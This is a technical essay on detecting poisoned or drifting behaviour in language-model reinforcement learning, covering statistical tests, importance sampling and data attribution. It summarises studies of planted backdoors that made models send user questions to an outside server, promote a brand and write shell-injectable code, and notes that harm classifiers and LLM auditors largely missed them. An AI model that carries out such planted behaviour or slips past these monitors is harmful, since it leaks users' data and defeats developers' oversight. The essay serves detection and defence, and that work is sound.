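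For the two libraries, suppose the bettor always stakes half its wealth on the new checkpoint using the rare library more often. Its wealth grows by half on each prompt where only the new checkpoint uses that library, halves where only the reference does, and otherwise stays the same. After 30 prompts of the first kind and 10 of the second, its wealth is $1.5^{30} \times 0.5^{10} \approx 187$, well above 20.

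Richter and colleagues tried the exact test on toxic language, using three open models whose safety training they had partly undone by fine-tuning. The test detected almost 80% of even the least altered versions of Llama 3 within 2,000 samples, and it needed fewer samples for versions that had been altered more. In their main check, the test raised false alarms in fewer than 5% of runs when it compared each original model with itself.

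The tolerance test was a little less reliable. Its false alarm rate exceeded 5% in two cases, with 3 false alarms in 24 runs. This could be chance, but the developer also has to estimate how far apart the models are to choose $\varepsilon$, and that estimate is uncertain. One way of choosing $\varepsilon$ was to measure how much the original model's behavior changed under different sampling settings, which gave a tolerance of 0.0038.

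Their main result, detection within hundreds of prompts, applies to behaviors that appear in many answers. A betting test would need about 5,700 prompts on average to detect a rise from 0.1% to 0.3%, even if the best stake were known in advance. Rare features also need a much smaller tolerance, because a test with a tolerance of 0.0038 would treat this rise as no change.

Richter and colleagues also warn that the test isn't designed for highly isolated changes such as backdoors, which general prompts may never trigger. If the whole rise came from one unusual kind of request, the developer would have to run the test on those requests separately.

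When each prompt has several rollouts, the bets, like the sample sizes, must account for the fact that rollouts from the same prompt are related. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) keeps a similar test valid by betting on the average of each group of related observations. For training rollouts, that means making one bet per prompt, on the average of its rollouts.

A change may also begin late in a run, after the bettor has lost most of its wealth. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by starting a new bettor with one unit of wealth at every step. The alarm can depend on the wealth of the richest bettor, which is a form of CUSUM, or on the bettors' total wealth. If the reference is known exactly and the threshold is $1/\alpha$, the average time to a false alarm is at least $1/\alpha$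 steps.

In practice, the method estimates the reference from a sample, and 30 examples were enough to control false alarms in the paper's experiments. I wouldn't rely on that number for a rare import, because almost certainly none of the 30 programs would use it.

### Variation between training runs

These tests can show that two checkpoints differ, but not that the difference is unusual, because two clean runs of the same recipe also end up differing in features such as imports and style. More rollouts reduce the sampling noise in each measured rate but not the variation between runs.

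Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the random seed:

| Seed | Average score | Answers without the requested final line | Median reasoning length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 10% | 132 words |
| 43 | 68.7 | 41% | 148 words |
| 44 | 76.4 | 3% | 152 words |

The range of 7.7 points was larger than any data or recipe effect the researchers measured in single runs. They calculate that reliably detecting the largest such effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs per recipe. That number is rough, since three runs are too few to estimate the true spread well. These runs used supervised fine-tuning, but the large swing in missing answer lines is a warning for anyone monitoring format.

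Reinforcement learning runs can also vary a lot, and not always in the same features. In *QLPO* (2026), three ordinary GRPO runs of a 7-billion-parameter model had an average accuracy of 68.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Their average reply length was 9,256 tokens, with a standard deviation of 1,076, or about 12% of the average. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), however, reply length changed similarly across two seeds, growing from 107 to 136 tokens in one run and from 106 to 126 in the other. One of Chang and colleagues' five runs went against the other four, so a single run can be misleading. There seems to be no general figure for the variation, so a developer has to measure it for each feature.

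Variation between runs can also hide tampering. In *When the World Lies*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) studied world models, which predict how an environment will respond to an agent's actions. They measured reconstruction quality and prediction error on clean data for four poisoned checkpoints and seven clean ones from independent training runs. Three of the poisoned checkpoints fell within the clean range on every metric, and the fourth was a clear outlier. In a separate test of longer predictions, a poisoned model drifted slightly more than a clean one, but without a paired clean reference, this difference was indistinguishable from the effect of a new seed.

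World models are very different from language models, and these were general measures of quality, not counts of the planted behavior. A count of the right feature might have separated the checkpoints better. Having so few clean runs can also cause false alarms. If a new clean run is equally likely to take any rank among eight, it has a 1 in 8 chance of exceeding all seven earlier ones. To reduce that chance to 5%, the developer would need 19 earlier runs.

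Few developers can afford 19 runs, which is why a paired clean run is so useful. The developer trains twice from the same checkpoint with the same seed and task order, leaving out only the suspect environment in the second run. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $r$ the correlation within a pair, the difference has the variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(A - B) = 2\sigma^2(1 - r)$$

With a correlation of 0.8, this is a fifth of the variance for unrelated runs, so a fifth as many pairs are needed.

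*Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* (2026) compares two training methods on geometry problems, using the same two seeds for each. The methods' score ranges overlapped, but both methods did better with the same seed, and the new method was ahead by about a point on each. Two seeds are very few, and the correlation between runs with the same seed may be weaker in longer training, because the models start to produce different rollouts and then learn from them. Control runs that share a seed can also help find the cause of a change.

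### Features too rare to sample

If a feature doesn't appear in any of $n$ independent rollouts, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below $3/n$. Kirouane and Petrocheilos apply this "rule of three" to the original model. It reasoned in Greek in none of 1,000 cases, which gives an upper limit of 0.3%. So a developer who sees no rare imports in 1,000 programs can't rule out that their rate rose from 0.1% to 0.3%. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take 3 million rollouts.

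Importance sampling can reduce this number. The developer samples from a modified model $q$ that shows the behavior more often, then gives each output a weight to correct for the modification:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(y_i)\,\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the original model, and $f$ is 1 if the output shows the behavior. An output that is 1,000 times as likely under $q$ as under $\pi$ counts for a thousandth as much.

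In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered models' internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, while keeping the altered models close to the originals. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

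The research group EleutherAI got mixed results when it tracked a behavior through training with importance sampling. It trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, on programs that exploit faulty verifiers, and used importance sampling to estimate how often the model would exploit other flaws at successive checkpoints. To produce more exploits, EleutherAI started the model's reasoning with a few words from a copy that already exploited such flaws. At the first checkpoint, direct sampling gave a rate of about 3 in 10,000, while importance sampling gave 3 in a billion. The early importance sampling estimates were too low by a factor of 100 to 100,000, but later ones were within a factor of about four.

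This was because they had sampled the wrong kind of reasoning. The borrowed words made the model reason about exploiting the verifier from the start, but most early exploits came from ordinary reasoning that happened to produce exploiting code. At one checkpoint, 35 of the 56 exploits contained no exploit-related words.

The slope of the estimates over the first few checkpoints was more useful than their level. It perfectly separated the six cases in which the exploit rate later passed 10% from the ten in which it didn't. EleutherAI cautions that this was an easy test, because it mostly required telling a model trained on exploits from models trained on other data. The test also used supervised fine-tuning, so the method still needs testing in reinforcement learning.

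Newer methods try to avoid choosing the route by hand. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) searches for a modified model by adjusting the original's weights, and tests this on more than 300 events as rare as one in a billion. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses only the original model but gives more of the sampling budget to partly written outputs that seem likely to produce the event.

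For a rare import, it may be easier to record the probability the model gives to the library's name when it reaches an import line, and average this over many programs, than to wait for the model to choose the library. This works less well if the model has already chosen a library in its reasoning, since the probability will then be close to 0 or 1.

### Setting the threshold

The threshold for a shift that matters should depend on the shift's consequences. A rise of 0.2 points in the use of a rare library could be serious if the library is unsafe and trivial if it is harmless. An attacker who knows the threshold can try to stay below it, so it should be lower for features that could do a lot of harm.

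The developer then decides how many false alarms per run are tolerable. The average number of checkpoints until a false alarm on each chart has to be at least

$$\text{ARL}_0 \ge \frac{\text{charts} \times \text{checkpoints}}{\text{tolerable false alarms per run}}$$

where ARL stands for average run length. SAS, a maker of statistical software, describes the standard way to design a CUSUM on this basis: choose its settings to give a long average run length when nothing has changed and a short one after a shift of the chosen size.

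Monitoring 20 features in 50 environments takes 1,000 charts. To average at most one false alarm per training run of 100 checkpoints, each chart needs an average run length of at least 100,000 checkpoints. The chart for the rare library meets this requirement at $h = 8$, where the average is about 300,000, and it detects a rise to 0.3% after about five checkpoints. If that is too slow, the developer can use more prompts per checkpoint or monitor fewer features.

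Before relying on the level, the developer should run the charts on samples redrawn from the reference, prompt by prompt, and on any earlier clean runs. The redrawn samples show whether chance sets off more alarms than planned. If the clean runs set off many more, ordinary training regularly moves the feature by more than the chosen shift. The developer must then accept a larger shift or spend more time reading flagged programs, because extra rollouts won't remove those alarms.

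## What does a planted behavior look like in the training logs?

In the clearest published case, the planted behavior was almost absent at the start of reinforcement learning and did not appear in the logs for well over a hundred steps. It then spread to nearly every rollout. Before reinforcement learning, Lai and colleagues planted a tendency in two models, the open Qwen3-8B and Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, to send the user's question to an outside server and use the reply in the answer. They then trained both on clean tasks with an unmodified reward. The server's replies were correct, so rollouts that contacted it passed more often than those in which the model worked alone.

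The tasks were ordinary questions in mathematics, databases, medicine and other subjects, and the prompts didn't mention any tools, so every call to the server came from the planted behavior. The server had the right answer to every training question, which is the best case for an attacker. Calls would probably spread more slowly with a less reliable server.

### The call rate during training

Before reinforcement learning, the models contacted the server in 0% to 0.2% of cases. Afterward they did so in 40% to 98% of cases on training prompts.

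In the main Qwen3-8B run, the call rate stayed at 0% for the first 144 steps, began to climb around step 160, and was near 100% by step 300. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the rate began to climb around step 40 and reached about 98%. When Lai and colleagues repeated the Haiku experiment with three random seeds, the rate rose sharply every time, but it ended between 40% and 65% and the timing varied.

The rise was much smaller on held-out questions unlike the training data. Qwen3-8B called the server on about 20% of them by step 600, and Claude Haiku 4.5 on about 13%. A fixed set of outside prompts would therefore have given a weaker signal than the training rollouts.

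In another version, the planted calls were tied to one kind of prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5's call rate on those prompts hardly changed for about 50 steps, then reached 73% by step 100, while its rate on other prompts stayed around 7%. Qwen3-8B's rate on the tied prompts rose from about 1% to 30% by step 220, and it never called the server on other prompts. An average over all prompts would have made both rises look smaller.

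Lai and colleagues also tracked the average advantage of rollouts with and without a call. Rollouts with a call had a higher average advantage before they became common, as the covariance relation predicts. The gap opened around step 80, roughly 80 steps before the call rate climbed, and the average advantage of rollouts with a call peaked near 0.9 around step 175.

This early warning is hard to reconcile with the reported call rate at step 80, which was exactly 0%, because calls can only have an average advantage if some rollouts make them. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Rounding or smoothing the curves may have hidden a few isolated calls. In any case, a developer with enough calls to calculate their advantage could have raised the alarm on the calls alone. The gap is likely to be more useful for a feature that is never completely absent, such as a rare import, because it can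 show that training favors the feature before its rate has moved much.

### Do the log-odds rise steadily?

If the advantage gap stays constant, the log-odds of a behavior should rise by the same amount at every step. Lai and colleagues published call rates that allow a rough check, though they come from a different Qwen3-8B run in which the rapid rise in calls began sooner. The two forecasts below use only the readings at steps 32 and 48. One extends a straight line through the log-odds, and the other through the rate itself.

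| Step | Call rate | Log-odds | Forecast from log-odds | Forecast from rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 6.2% | −2.7 | | |
| 48 | 15.6% | −1.7 | | |
| 64 | 28.1% | −0.9 | 34% | 25% |
| 80 | 53.1% | 0.1 | 59% | 34% |
| 96 | 81.2% | 1.5 | 80% | 44% |
| 112 | 93.8% | 2.7 | 92% | 53% |
| 128 | 98.4% | 4.1 | 97% | 62% |
| 144 | 96.9% | 3.4 | 99% | 72% |

The log-odds rose by 0.7 to 1.4 in every interval up to step 128. The average rise from step 32 to step 112 was 0.068 per step. All the published rates are multiples of 1/64, which suggests that each comes from a single batch of 16 tasks with four rollouts per task. With so few rollouts, the rise is about as steady as anyone could expect, and the dip at the end is only one fewer call.

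Extrapolating the log-odds at step 48 would have predicted that half of all rollouts would call the server by step 74. They reached that level at about step 78. Extending the rate in a straight line would have predicted step 107.

The first forecast was accurate partly by luck. Chance variation in either of the two batches could easily have moved it to around step 65 or step 100, so a developer would do better to pool several steps for each reading. Even a forecast of step 100 would have been a useful warning, though, because it would have come when only 10 of 64 rollouts made a call.

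The same arithmetic helps explain how a chart can stay at 0% for so long. In log-odds, going from 0.01% to 1% is as far as going from 50% to 99%. At 0.068 per step, the rise to 1% takes about 68 steps. With batches of 64, those steps would include more than 4,000 rollouts but only around nine calls, so most batches would show none.

### Reward and accuracy

Reward can rise, fall or stay level while a planted behavior spreads, so the reward chart doesn't reliably show the behavior. In the run above, accuracy on the training tasks rose from 44% to 97%, and a developer who looked only at the reward chart would have seen an unusually successful run.

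Separating the rollouts by whether they made a call gives a different picture. If $c$ is the call rate and calls always lead to a correct answer, the accuracy of the remaining rollouts is

$$a = \frac{\text{overall accuracy} - c}{1 - c}$$

At step 80 this gives $(0.797 - 0.531)/(1 - 0.531) \approx 57\%$. Up to step 96, the estimates range from 37% to 57% with no clear trend. So the model was probably getting little better at the tasks themselves, and Lai and colleagues interpret the matching curves the same way. The formula is approximate because a few calls led to wrong answers. A developer with the full log could compare the two groups directly.

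Task performance can also stay flat. Guo and colleagues compared models trained on clean data with models trained on the same data plus a small poisoned portion, which taught them to comply with harmful requests when a trigger appeared. Across five models and three kinds of task, scores on ordinary benchmarks differed by at most 0.4 percentage points in 13 of 15 comparisons. The largest difference was 1.4 points, and the poisoned model scored higher.

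When the trigger was present, the poisoned models gave at least one harmful answer in eight attempts to 61–76% of harmful requests, compared with 11–26% for the models trained on clean data. Without the trigger, the two groups scored about the same on safety tests. The overall reward and entropy curves also showed no notable difference.

One curve that did change in Guo and colleagues' experiment was the spread of rewards within a group, which shrank on the poisoned tasks as the behavior took hold. A developer could see this only by logging the spread separately for each source of tasks. Even then, it would be a weak clue, because the spread also shrinks on ordinary tasks once a model solves them reliably.

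*Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) studied training in which several participants share rollouts and each updates its own copy of the model. When a malicious participant supplied a quarter of the rollouts, an import of that participant's library spread to more than half of the programs that the honest participants' models wrote. The reward fell noticeably during these runs.

Blagoev and colleagues have no firm explanation for the drop, but their examples suggest one. Some programs called a function that the library didn't contain, so they would have failed. Others imported the library and never used it. The researchers counted neither kind as a successful attack, so a count of imports would have been higher than their reported success rate. Unused imports and calls to nonexistent functions are easy to log, and either would be a good reason to read the programs.

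This matters for the two-library example, which assumes that solutions using either library pass equally often. A model may make more mistakes with an unfamiliar library at first.

### Side effects on other prompts

The server in Lai and colleagues' experiments could also change what the model wrote when it made no call. In one experiment, the server added a recommendation for Bambu Lab, a maker of 3D printers, to its correct answers. Qwen3-8B copied the recommendation into its replies, and training then reinforced it along with the answer.

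On 103 held-out questions about which 3D printer to buy, mentions of Bambu Lab rose from 7% at the start of training to 68% by step 380. Mentions of Creality, the brand the model originally preferred, fell from 64% to 21%, and Bambu Lab overtook it around step 220. A panel with product questions would have shown this clearly if it had included questions about printers.

The behavior may have been easier to notice in the training rollouts. The copied text would have appeared next to answers about mathematics and medicine, where a printer brand is out of place. Lai and colleagues didn't try counting every word by environment, but this would probably have revealed the brand even if nobody had listed it in advance.

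In another experiment, the server added examples of insecure code instead. The code inserted a user's text directly into a shell command, which can let a malicious user run their own commands. Every 10 steps, the researchers gave the model 300 held-out programming prompts, discarded any response that contacted the server, and searched the rest for this pattern. The share of insecure responses rose from 6% to 72%.

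A control run without the planted behavior stayed at 2% throughout, which is strong evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning on these tasks didn't cause the rise. The amount of poisoned data also mattered, since two Qwen3-8B runs with less of it ended at 26% and 52%. In another open model, Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, the rise was much smaller, from around 10% to around 20%. The researchers report no such control for the brand experiment, although a 61-point jump toward the brand the server recommended is unlikely to be due to chance.

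### Planted behaviors that did not grow

A planted behavior doesn't always spread. When Lai and colleagues repeated the 600-step procedure on a Qwen3-8B checkpoint with a weaker planted tendency, the call rate did not rise sharply.

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model samples, so the starting rate matters. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) measured this by rewarding models only for producing one particular movie quote. A model that started at 3.5% showed little progress for 40 steps and then reached 99.9%. One that started at 0.5% reached only 10%, and one that started at 0.3% reached 0.7%. Models that never produced the quote at the start never learned it. These were different models, but the one that stalled at 10% reached 98.7% after Clay and colleagues raised its starting rate to 14%.

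There is no universal cutoff, because the calls in Lai and colleagues' study grew from a rate of 0.2% or less. The number of rollouts also matters. A 600-step run with 64 rollouts per step produces 38,400 rollouts. A behavior with a rate of 0.1% would appear about 38 times even if its rate never grew, which gives training something to reinforce. At a rate of one in 100,000, it would probably not appear at all.

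A common behavior can also fail to grow. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) planted a behavior during pretraining and measured the share of prompts on which it appeared at least once in 32 attempts. The share was 22.5% after supervised fine-tuning, 24.2% after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and 20.0% after GRPO. The most likely explanation is that the behavior earned no extra reward. But this was a single run, and the measure could miss a change in frequency because it counts a prompt the same way whether the behavior appeared in one attempt or all 32.

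The brand experiment failed on Claude Haiku 4.5 for a different reason. The model recognized the recommendation as advertising and declined, with replies such as "I won't copy that message about Bambu Lab." But its safety training did not stop it from contacting the server, so it still passed on users' questions. The refusals would also stand out in a log of rollouts on unrelated tasks.

### What the detectors caught

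Lai and colleagues tried two existing methods on 1% samples of the training rollouts. Llama Guard 3, a classifier for harmful content, flagged 13 of 409 rollouts from the Claude Haiku 4.5 run, and none of the 13 contained a call to the server. This is unsurprising, since a request for the answer to a mathematics problem contains nothing toxic or dangerous.

The other method used Claude Haiku as an auditor. The researchers refined its instructions several times, and the final version described requests to outside addresses as suspicious. The auditor flagged 22 rollouts, one of which contained a real call (4.5% precision). The paper doesn't report how many calls the sample contained, so it is unclear how many the auditor missed.

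Blagoev and colleagues had more success with a language-model judge. It read every shared solution, and those it rejected earned no reward. This completely prevented the spread of the planted import and of a planted phrase in mathematics solutions. A 14-billion-parameter judge accepted 3.75% of solutions with the planted phrase when it wrote out its criticism first, but 86% when it gave only a verdict. A 32-billion-parameter judge accepted 37% even with written criticism.

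The best judge also rejected about a quarter of good solutions. That error rate may be tolerable for filtering training data, but it is too high for an alarm about a rare behavior. If 0.3% of solutions contained the planted phrase, only about 1% of the judge's rejections would be correct.

Neither team tested a plain count of the outside addresses each rollout contacts, so its results here are inferred. The tasks in Lai and colleagues' environment didn't need a network connection, so the expected count was zero. Nearly every recorded connection would have been a planted call, and the planted calls would all have gone to the same server from tasks in unrelated subjects. In the run with published rates, the count would have been about 4 in 64 rollouts at step 32, when accuracy still looked ordinary.

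An early alarm would also have limited the damage, because every call sends a question to the attacker. At the growth rate in that run, the model would send about ten questions before the call rate reached 1% and about 650 before it reached 50%.

The ROME case in *Let It Flow* supports this inference, although nobody had planted the behavior. The first warning in that case came from a firewall.

A plain count of addresses would work less well where the model has to browse the web. The developer would then have to rank new addresses by how many tasks they appear in, as with new packages. The count also can't detect the brand preference or the insecure code in the finished model, because both appear in answers that contact no server. To find those, the developer would need separate counts of product names and coding idioms.

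## How can drift caused by learning be told from drift caused by a poison?

Five tests can help a developer find the cause of a drift. They range from rerunning stored programs to asking a supplier who edited a file and why. The tests separate useful learning from other causes fairly well, but telling a poison from an honest mistake in an environment is much harder because both can change the reward in the same way.

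Suppose the supplier of the invented shop reports environment delivers an update at step 360 of a training run. At step 400, an alarm goes off because the rare library's share has risen from 0.1% to 0.3%. Since the update, the model has written 70,000 programs in that environment, and 140 of them use the rare library.

### Does the feature help with the task?

The easiest test is to have a coding model rewrite each of the 140 programs to use the common library and change nothing else. The developer then runs both versions on new inputs and checks the results without the supplier's verifier. If the model in training had learned that the rare library handles time zones better, the rewritten programs would make more mistakes. Here, 108 of the originals and 107 of the rewrites are correct.

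The size of the advantage to look for depends on how fast the feature drifts. With the step size of 0.1 from the earlier examples, a rise from 0.1% to 0.3% in 40 steps requires an advantage gap of about 0.27, or roughly 14 percentage points in pass rate. If the two versions give different results for only 11 of the 140 programs, chance would typically move the comparison by 2 or 3 points, so a 14-point benefit would be obvious. But the swap would miss a half-point benefit, which could produce the same drift over 1,000 steps.

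A rewrite also keeps the original program's structure, which the model may have chosen because of the library. The developer can therefore have the checkpoint solve the same tasks from scratch twice, with the prompt naming a different library each time. Yang and colleagues use a similar comparison to define spurious tool use, which requires that answers using the tool succeed no more often than answers without it.

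### Does the reward favor it?

The next test compares rollouts for the same task, as OpenAI did with the goblins. Of the 140 rollouts with the rare library, 105 (75%) passed the supplier's verifier, compared with 58% of the other rollouts for the same tasks. This 17-point difference is large enough to explain the drift, but the swap showed no difference in correctness, so the verifier must be rewarding something other than correctness.

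The developer breaks the score into its parts to find the cause. Programs that use the rare library and programs that use the common one do equally well on every test except one, which compares a column of dates with stored text, character by character. The rare library writes dates in the stored format by default. The task description doesn't specify that format, so many correct programs that use the common library fail the test.

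Faults like this are common. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited SWE-Gym, a public collection of software tasks for training. Two language models looked for tests that might reject correct solutions. A test counted as faulty only if it rejected an actual alternative fix that followed the task description. Of 2,001 tasks, 55% had a faulty test, and about a fifth of those cases involved an exact string.

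The faults caused most of their harm on tasks the model sometimes solved, because it learned almost nothing from the others. Faulty tasks that it sometimes solved supplied about a fifth of the groups it learned from. In those groups, training can favor whichever details happen to match the test.

### Is the drift concentrated in one environment?

If $\Delta_e$ is the change in the feature's rate in environment $e$ since the frozen reference, and there are $K$ environments, the local part of the change is

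$$D_e = \Delta_e - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq e} \Delta_j$$

Subtracting the average change in the other environments removes changes that affect every environment, such as a general shift in coding style. In the example, the developer samples 10,000 new programs per environment from the checkpoint. The programs have to be new because shop reports set off the alarm partly by having a high count, so reusing the old programs would tend to overstate the rise. The rate has risen by 0.20 percentage points in shop reports and by an average of 0.02 points in the other 49 environments, so $D_e$ is 0.18 points. Chance would typically move $D_e$ by about 0.06 points.

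This test works poorly when behavior transfers between environments. The goblins increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt that earned the reward, so a comparison of log-odds would have found almost no change specific to that prompt. A comparison in percentage points can point to the wrong environment as the source. If a feature rises from 0.1% to 0.3% in its source, the same shift in log-odds would raise it from 5% to about 14% in an environment where it was already more common.

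Training on one task can strongly affect performance on another, and the effect can be larger in one direction than the other. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) reports training a small model separately on each of six social environments and testing each version on all six. Training on one price-negotiation environment raised the score on another from 0.174 to 0.491, while training on the second raised the score on the first from 0.318 to 0.502. These are task scores, but unrewarded features may well spread similarly.

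Transfer can also occur between unrelated tasks. In *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) used prompts on which a model was almost evenly split between two ordinary words, such as "tie" and "jacket". They trained the model on code, which changed some of these choices, and then trained a fresh copy of the original on 5,664 of the resulting one-word answers. This copy scored 5.3 points higher on a programming benchmark than a control trained on the same words paired with the wrong prompts. The word choices therefore carried information about the coding training.

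The advantage gap can help locate the source of the drift. A feature can transfer to other environments even if their rewards don't favor it. If rollouts that use the rare library score higher than others only in shop reports, that environment is the likely source, even if the library now appears in every environment.

### Does it vanish without the environment?

A paired control run directly tests whether learning or a poison caused the drift. The developer repeats steps 360 to 400 without training on shop reports. The control model still answers shop reports tasks so that the developer can measure the rate.

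Removing any environment changes the training somewhat, so the developer also needs runs that leave out a different environment of the same size. With three seeds each, the results might be:

| Environment left out | Rare library's rate at step 400 |
|---|---|
| Shop reports | 0.10%, 0.12%, 0.11% |
| Another of the same size | 0.27%, 0.33%, 0.28% |

These six runs take 240 steps, or 60% of what it cost to reach step 400.

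*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) shows why the comparison and the repeats matter. The experiment used extra reward to strengthen a small model's habit of answering one nonsense word with another. In an early version, leaving out the rollouts that had earned the extra reward lowered the habit's rate by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Leaving out the same number of random rollouts had no effect. But in the main experiment, three runs with identical settings ended with rates of 100%, 40% and 70%, so a single control run could easily have been misleading.

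A control run can identify the source of a drift but not whether anyone intended it. Without the environment, the effect of a date test would disappear whether the test was careless or deliberate.

The apparent source may also be only where the behavior grew, not where it began. In the experiments by Lai and colleagues, leaving out the reinforcement learning tasks would have stopped the growth and made a clean environment look suspect, even though the poison came from an earlier training stage. Their unpoisoned control avoided this problem, but they could run it only because they knew what they had planted.

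A narrower control run can be more informative. If the developer keeps the shop reports but restores the old date test, and the drift disappears, the change to the test caused it.

### When environments interact

Removing one environment at a time can miss the cause completely. Suppose that two environments, A and B, contain the same date test because their supplier reused the code:

| Environments left in | Rare library's rate |
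|---|---|
| Neither | 0.11% |
| A only | 0.27% |
| B only | 0.28% |
| Both | 0.30% |

Removing A lowers the rate by only 0.02 points and removing B by 0.03, but removing both lowers it by 0.19. A fairer measure is the Shapley value, which averages each environment's contribution over every possible order of adding them. A adds 0.16 points if it comes first and 0.02 if it comes second, for an average of 0.09. B's average is 0.10, and the two averages add up to the full 0.19.

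*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example in which three AI agents share a task. Their reference contributions were 3, 11 and 0, but measuring contributions by removing one agent at a time gave 0, 8 and 0.

Data can also reinforce a behavior that comes mainly from another source. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied Tülu 3, an open model that wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. They traced this to about 250 training examples that corrected false claims about inventions. When they retrained the model without those examples, it rejected fewer true claims. Removing the rest of the dataset containing those examples, which taught the model more generally to push back against users, also reduced these rejections.

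Exact Shapley values are rarely feasible to compute. An experiment in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) with eight groups of arithmetic problems required training on all 256 combinations with three seeds each. With 50 environments there would be about $10^{15}$ combinations. A practical compromise is to group environments by supplier or shared code and remove a whole group at once. The values can also depend on the checkpoint, since some interactions between pairs of groups in the experiment changed sign during training.

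### Attribution without retraining

Data attribution methods try to avoid this retraining by estimating which training examples caused a behavior. Many use gradients, which show how each example would change the model's weights. These methods usually assume that the effect of removing a set of examples is the sum of the effects of removing each one. *Bergson* (2026), a paper on an open-source attribution library, states this assumption explicitly. It fails for A and B in the table.

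The results are best when the cause is narrow. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. They had each method choose 6,000 examples to remove, then retrained the model and measured how often it gave misaligned answers:

| Method | Bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
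|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| Gradients (EK-FAC) | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Changes in the model's internal activity | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe (a simple classifier of internal activity) | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |

The gradient method found slightly more of the bad examples than the activity-based method but left about twice as much misbehavior. A method can therefore find more bad examples and still miss more of those that cause the misbehavior.

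Most methods did no better than random removal on broader habits, such as using bold text or telling users that their feelings are valid. Even deleting all the bold markup from the training data didn't reduce the share of answers with bold text. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model already had these habits and that almost any chat training brings them out. They used a small sample of the data and a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, so full training may give different results.

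Whole sources may be easier to identify than single examples. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* traced an open model's increased compliance with harmful requests to its training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Removing the 30,000 most suspicious of the 378,000 pairs and retraining cut the behavior by 63%. Removing all pairs from the four worst of the 20 models that generated the data cut it by 84%. Scoring the data cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with gradients and $500 with a language-model judge. *Concept Influence* (2026) also found probes about as accurate as standard gradient methods and more than ten times faster.

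These results all come from training on fixed examples, and the evidence for reinforcement learning is less encouraging. In Nautiyal's experiment, about 40% of the rollouts that gradient methods selected were true causes, compared with 9% by chance. But ranking training steps by gradient size, with no information about the behavior, did about as well. The methods had found the steps in which the model learned a lot, but did no better than chance at picking out the causes within those steps.

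When Nautiyal scored rollouts individually, the result for one checkpoint changed from positive to inconclusive with a new set of samples. *BXRL* (2026) also points out that a reinforcement learning update can change the data the model collects in later rounds, an effect that attribution within a single round doesn't measure.

So a developer should use attribution to choose control runs. *Under the Influence* (2026) found that influential examples don't always contain the behavior, so reading the top-ranked examples isn't enough to confirm a cause. Retraining is a stronger check, but it can be expensive. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, it took about 5,700 GPU-hours, or about $14,000 at the $2.50 an hour that Goodfire assumes.

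### What do the files, history and authors reveal?

Reading an environment's files takes little effort, but finding out who changed them and why requires skilled people and the supplier's cooperation. That cooperation can be hard to get in a market that, as Barber and Denain note, operates largely in private. The developer can make the investigation easier by using the purchase contract to require a full change history and named authors.

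In the example, the update replaced the expected output of 60 tasks. The supplier explains that a contractor regenerated these outputs with a script that used the rare library. The developer then discovers that the same contractor had become a maintainer of the library two months earlier. This looks suspicious, but maintainers also tend to use their library in their work.

The review should cover the tools and the simulator as well as the verifier. A developer who read only the verifier's code would miss tampering like that of Rathbun and colleagues, who altered a simulator so that the attacker's chosen action was the best one available.

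A fault in the files is weak evidence of a poison, because ordinary environments have many faults. *LEGO-RL* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, reports that in 2.5% of cases the grader applied the reference solution itself, which made the reward independent of the agent's work. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an audit in which AI agents tried to pass 1,860 tasks without solving them and succeeded on 22%.

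Language models can help with the reading, though they make mistakes too. In the SWE-Gym audit, two of the researchers checked 45 of the flagged requirements without seeing the models' verdicts, and for 33 of them both agreed that the task left the point open.

### A poison can earn its reward honestly

The most serious objection to these tests is that a poisoned feature can be useful. The planted server calls in Lai and colleagues' experiments returned correct answers, so they would have passed the swap test and looked like useful learning. A feature's link with reward explains why it spread, but doesn't show that the feature is safe or that the link arose by accident.

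| Test | Useful learning | Accidental bias | Poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feature helps with the task | Yes | No | Sometimes |
| The reward favors it | Yes | Usually | Usually |
| It is concentrated in one environment | Sometimes | Often | Often |
| It vanishes in the control run | If that environment taught it | Yes, if that environment caused it | Usually |
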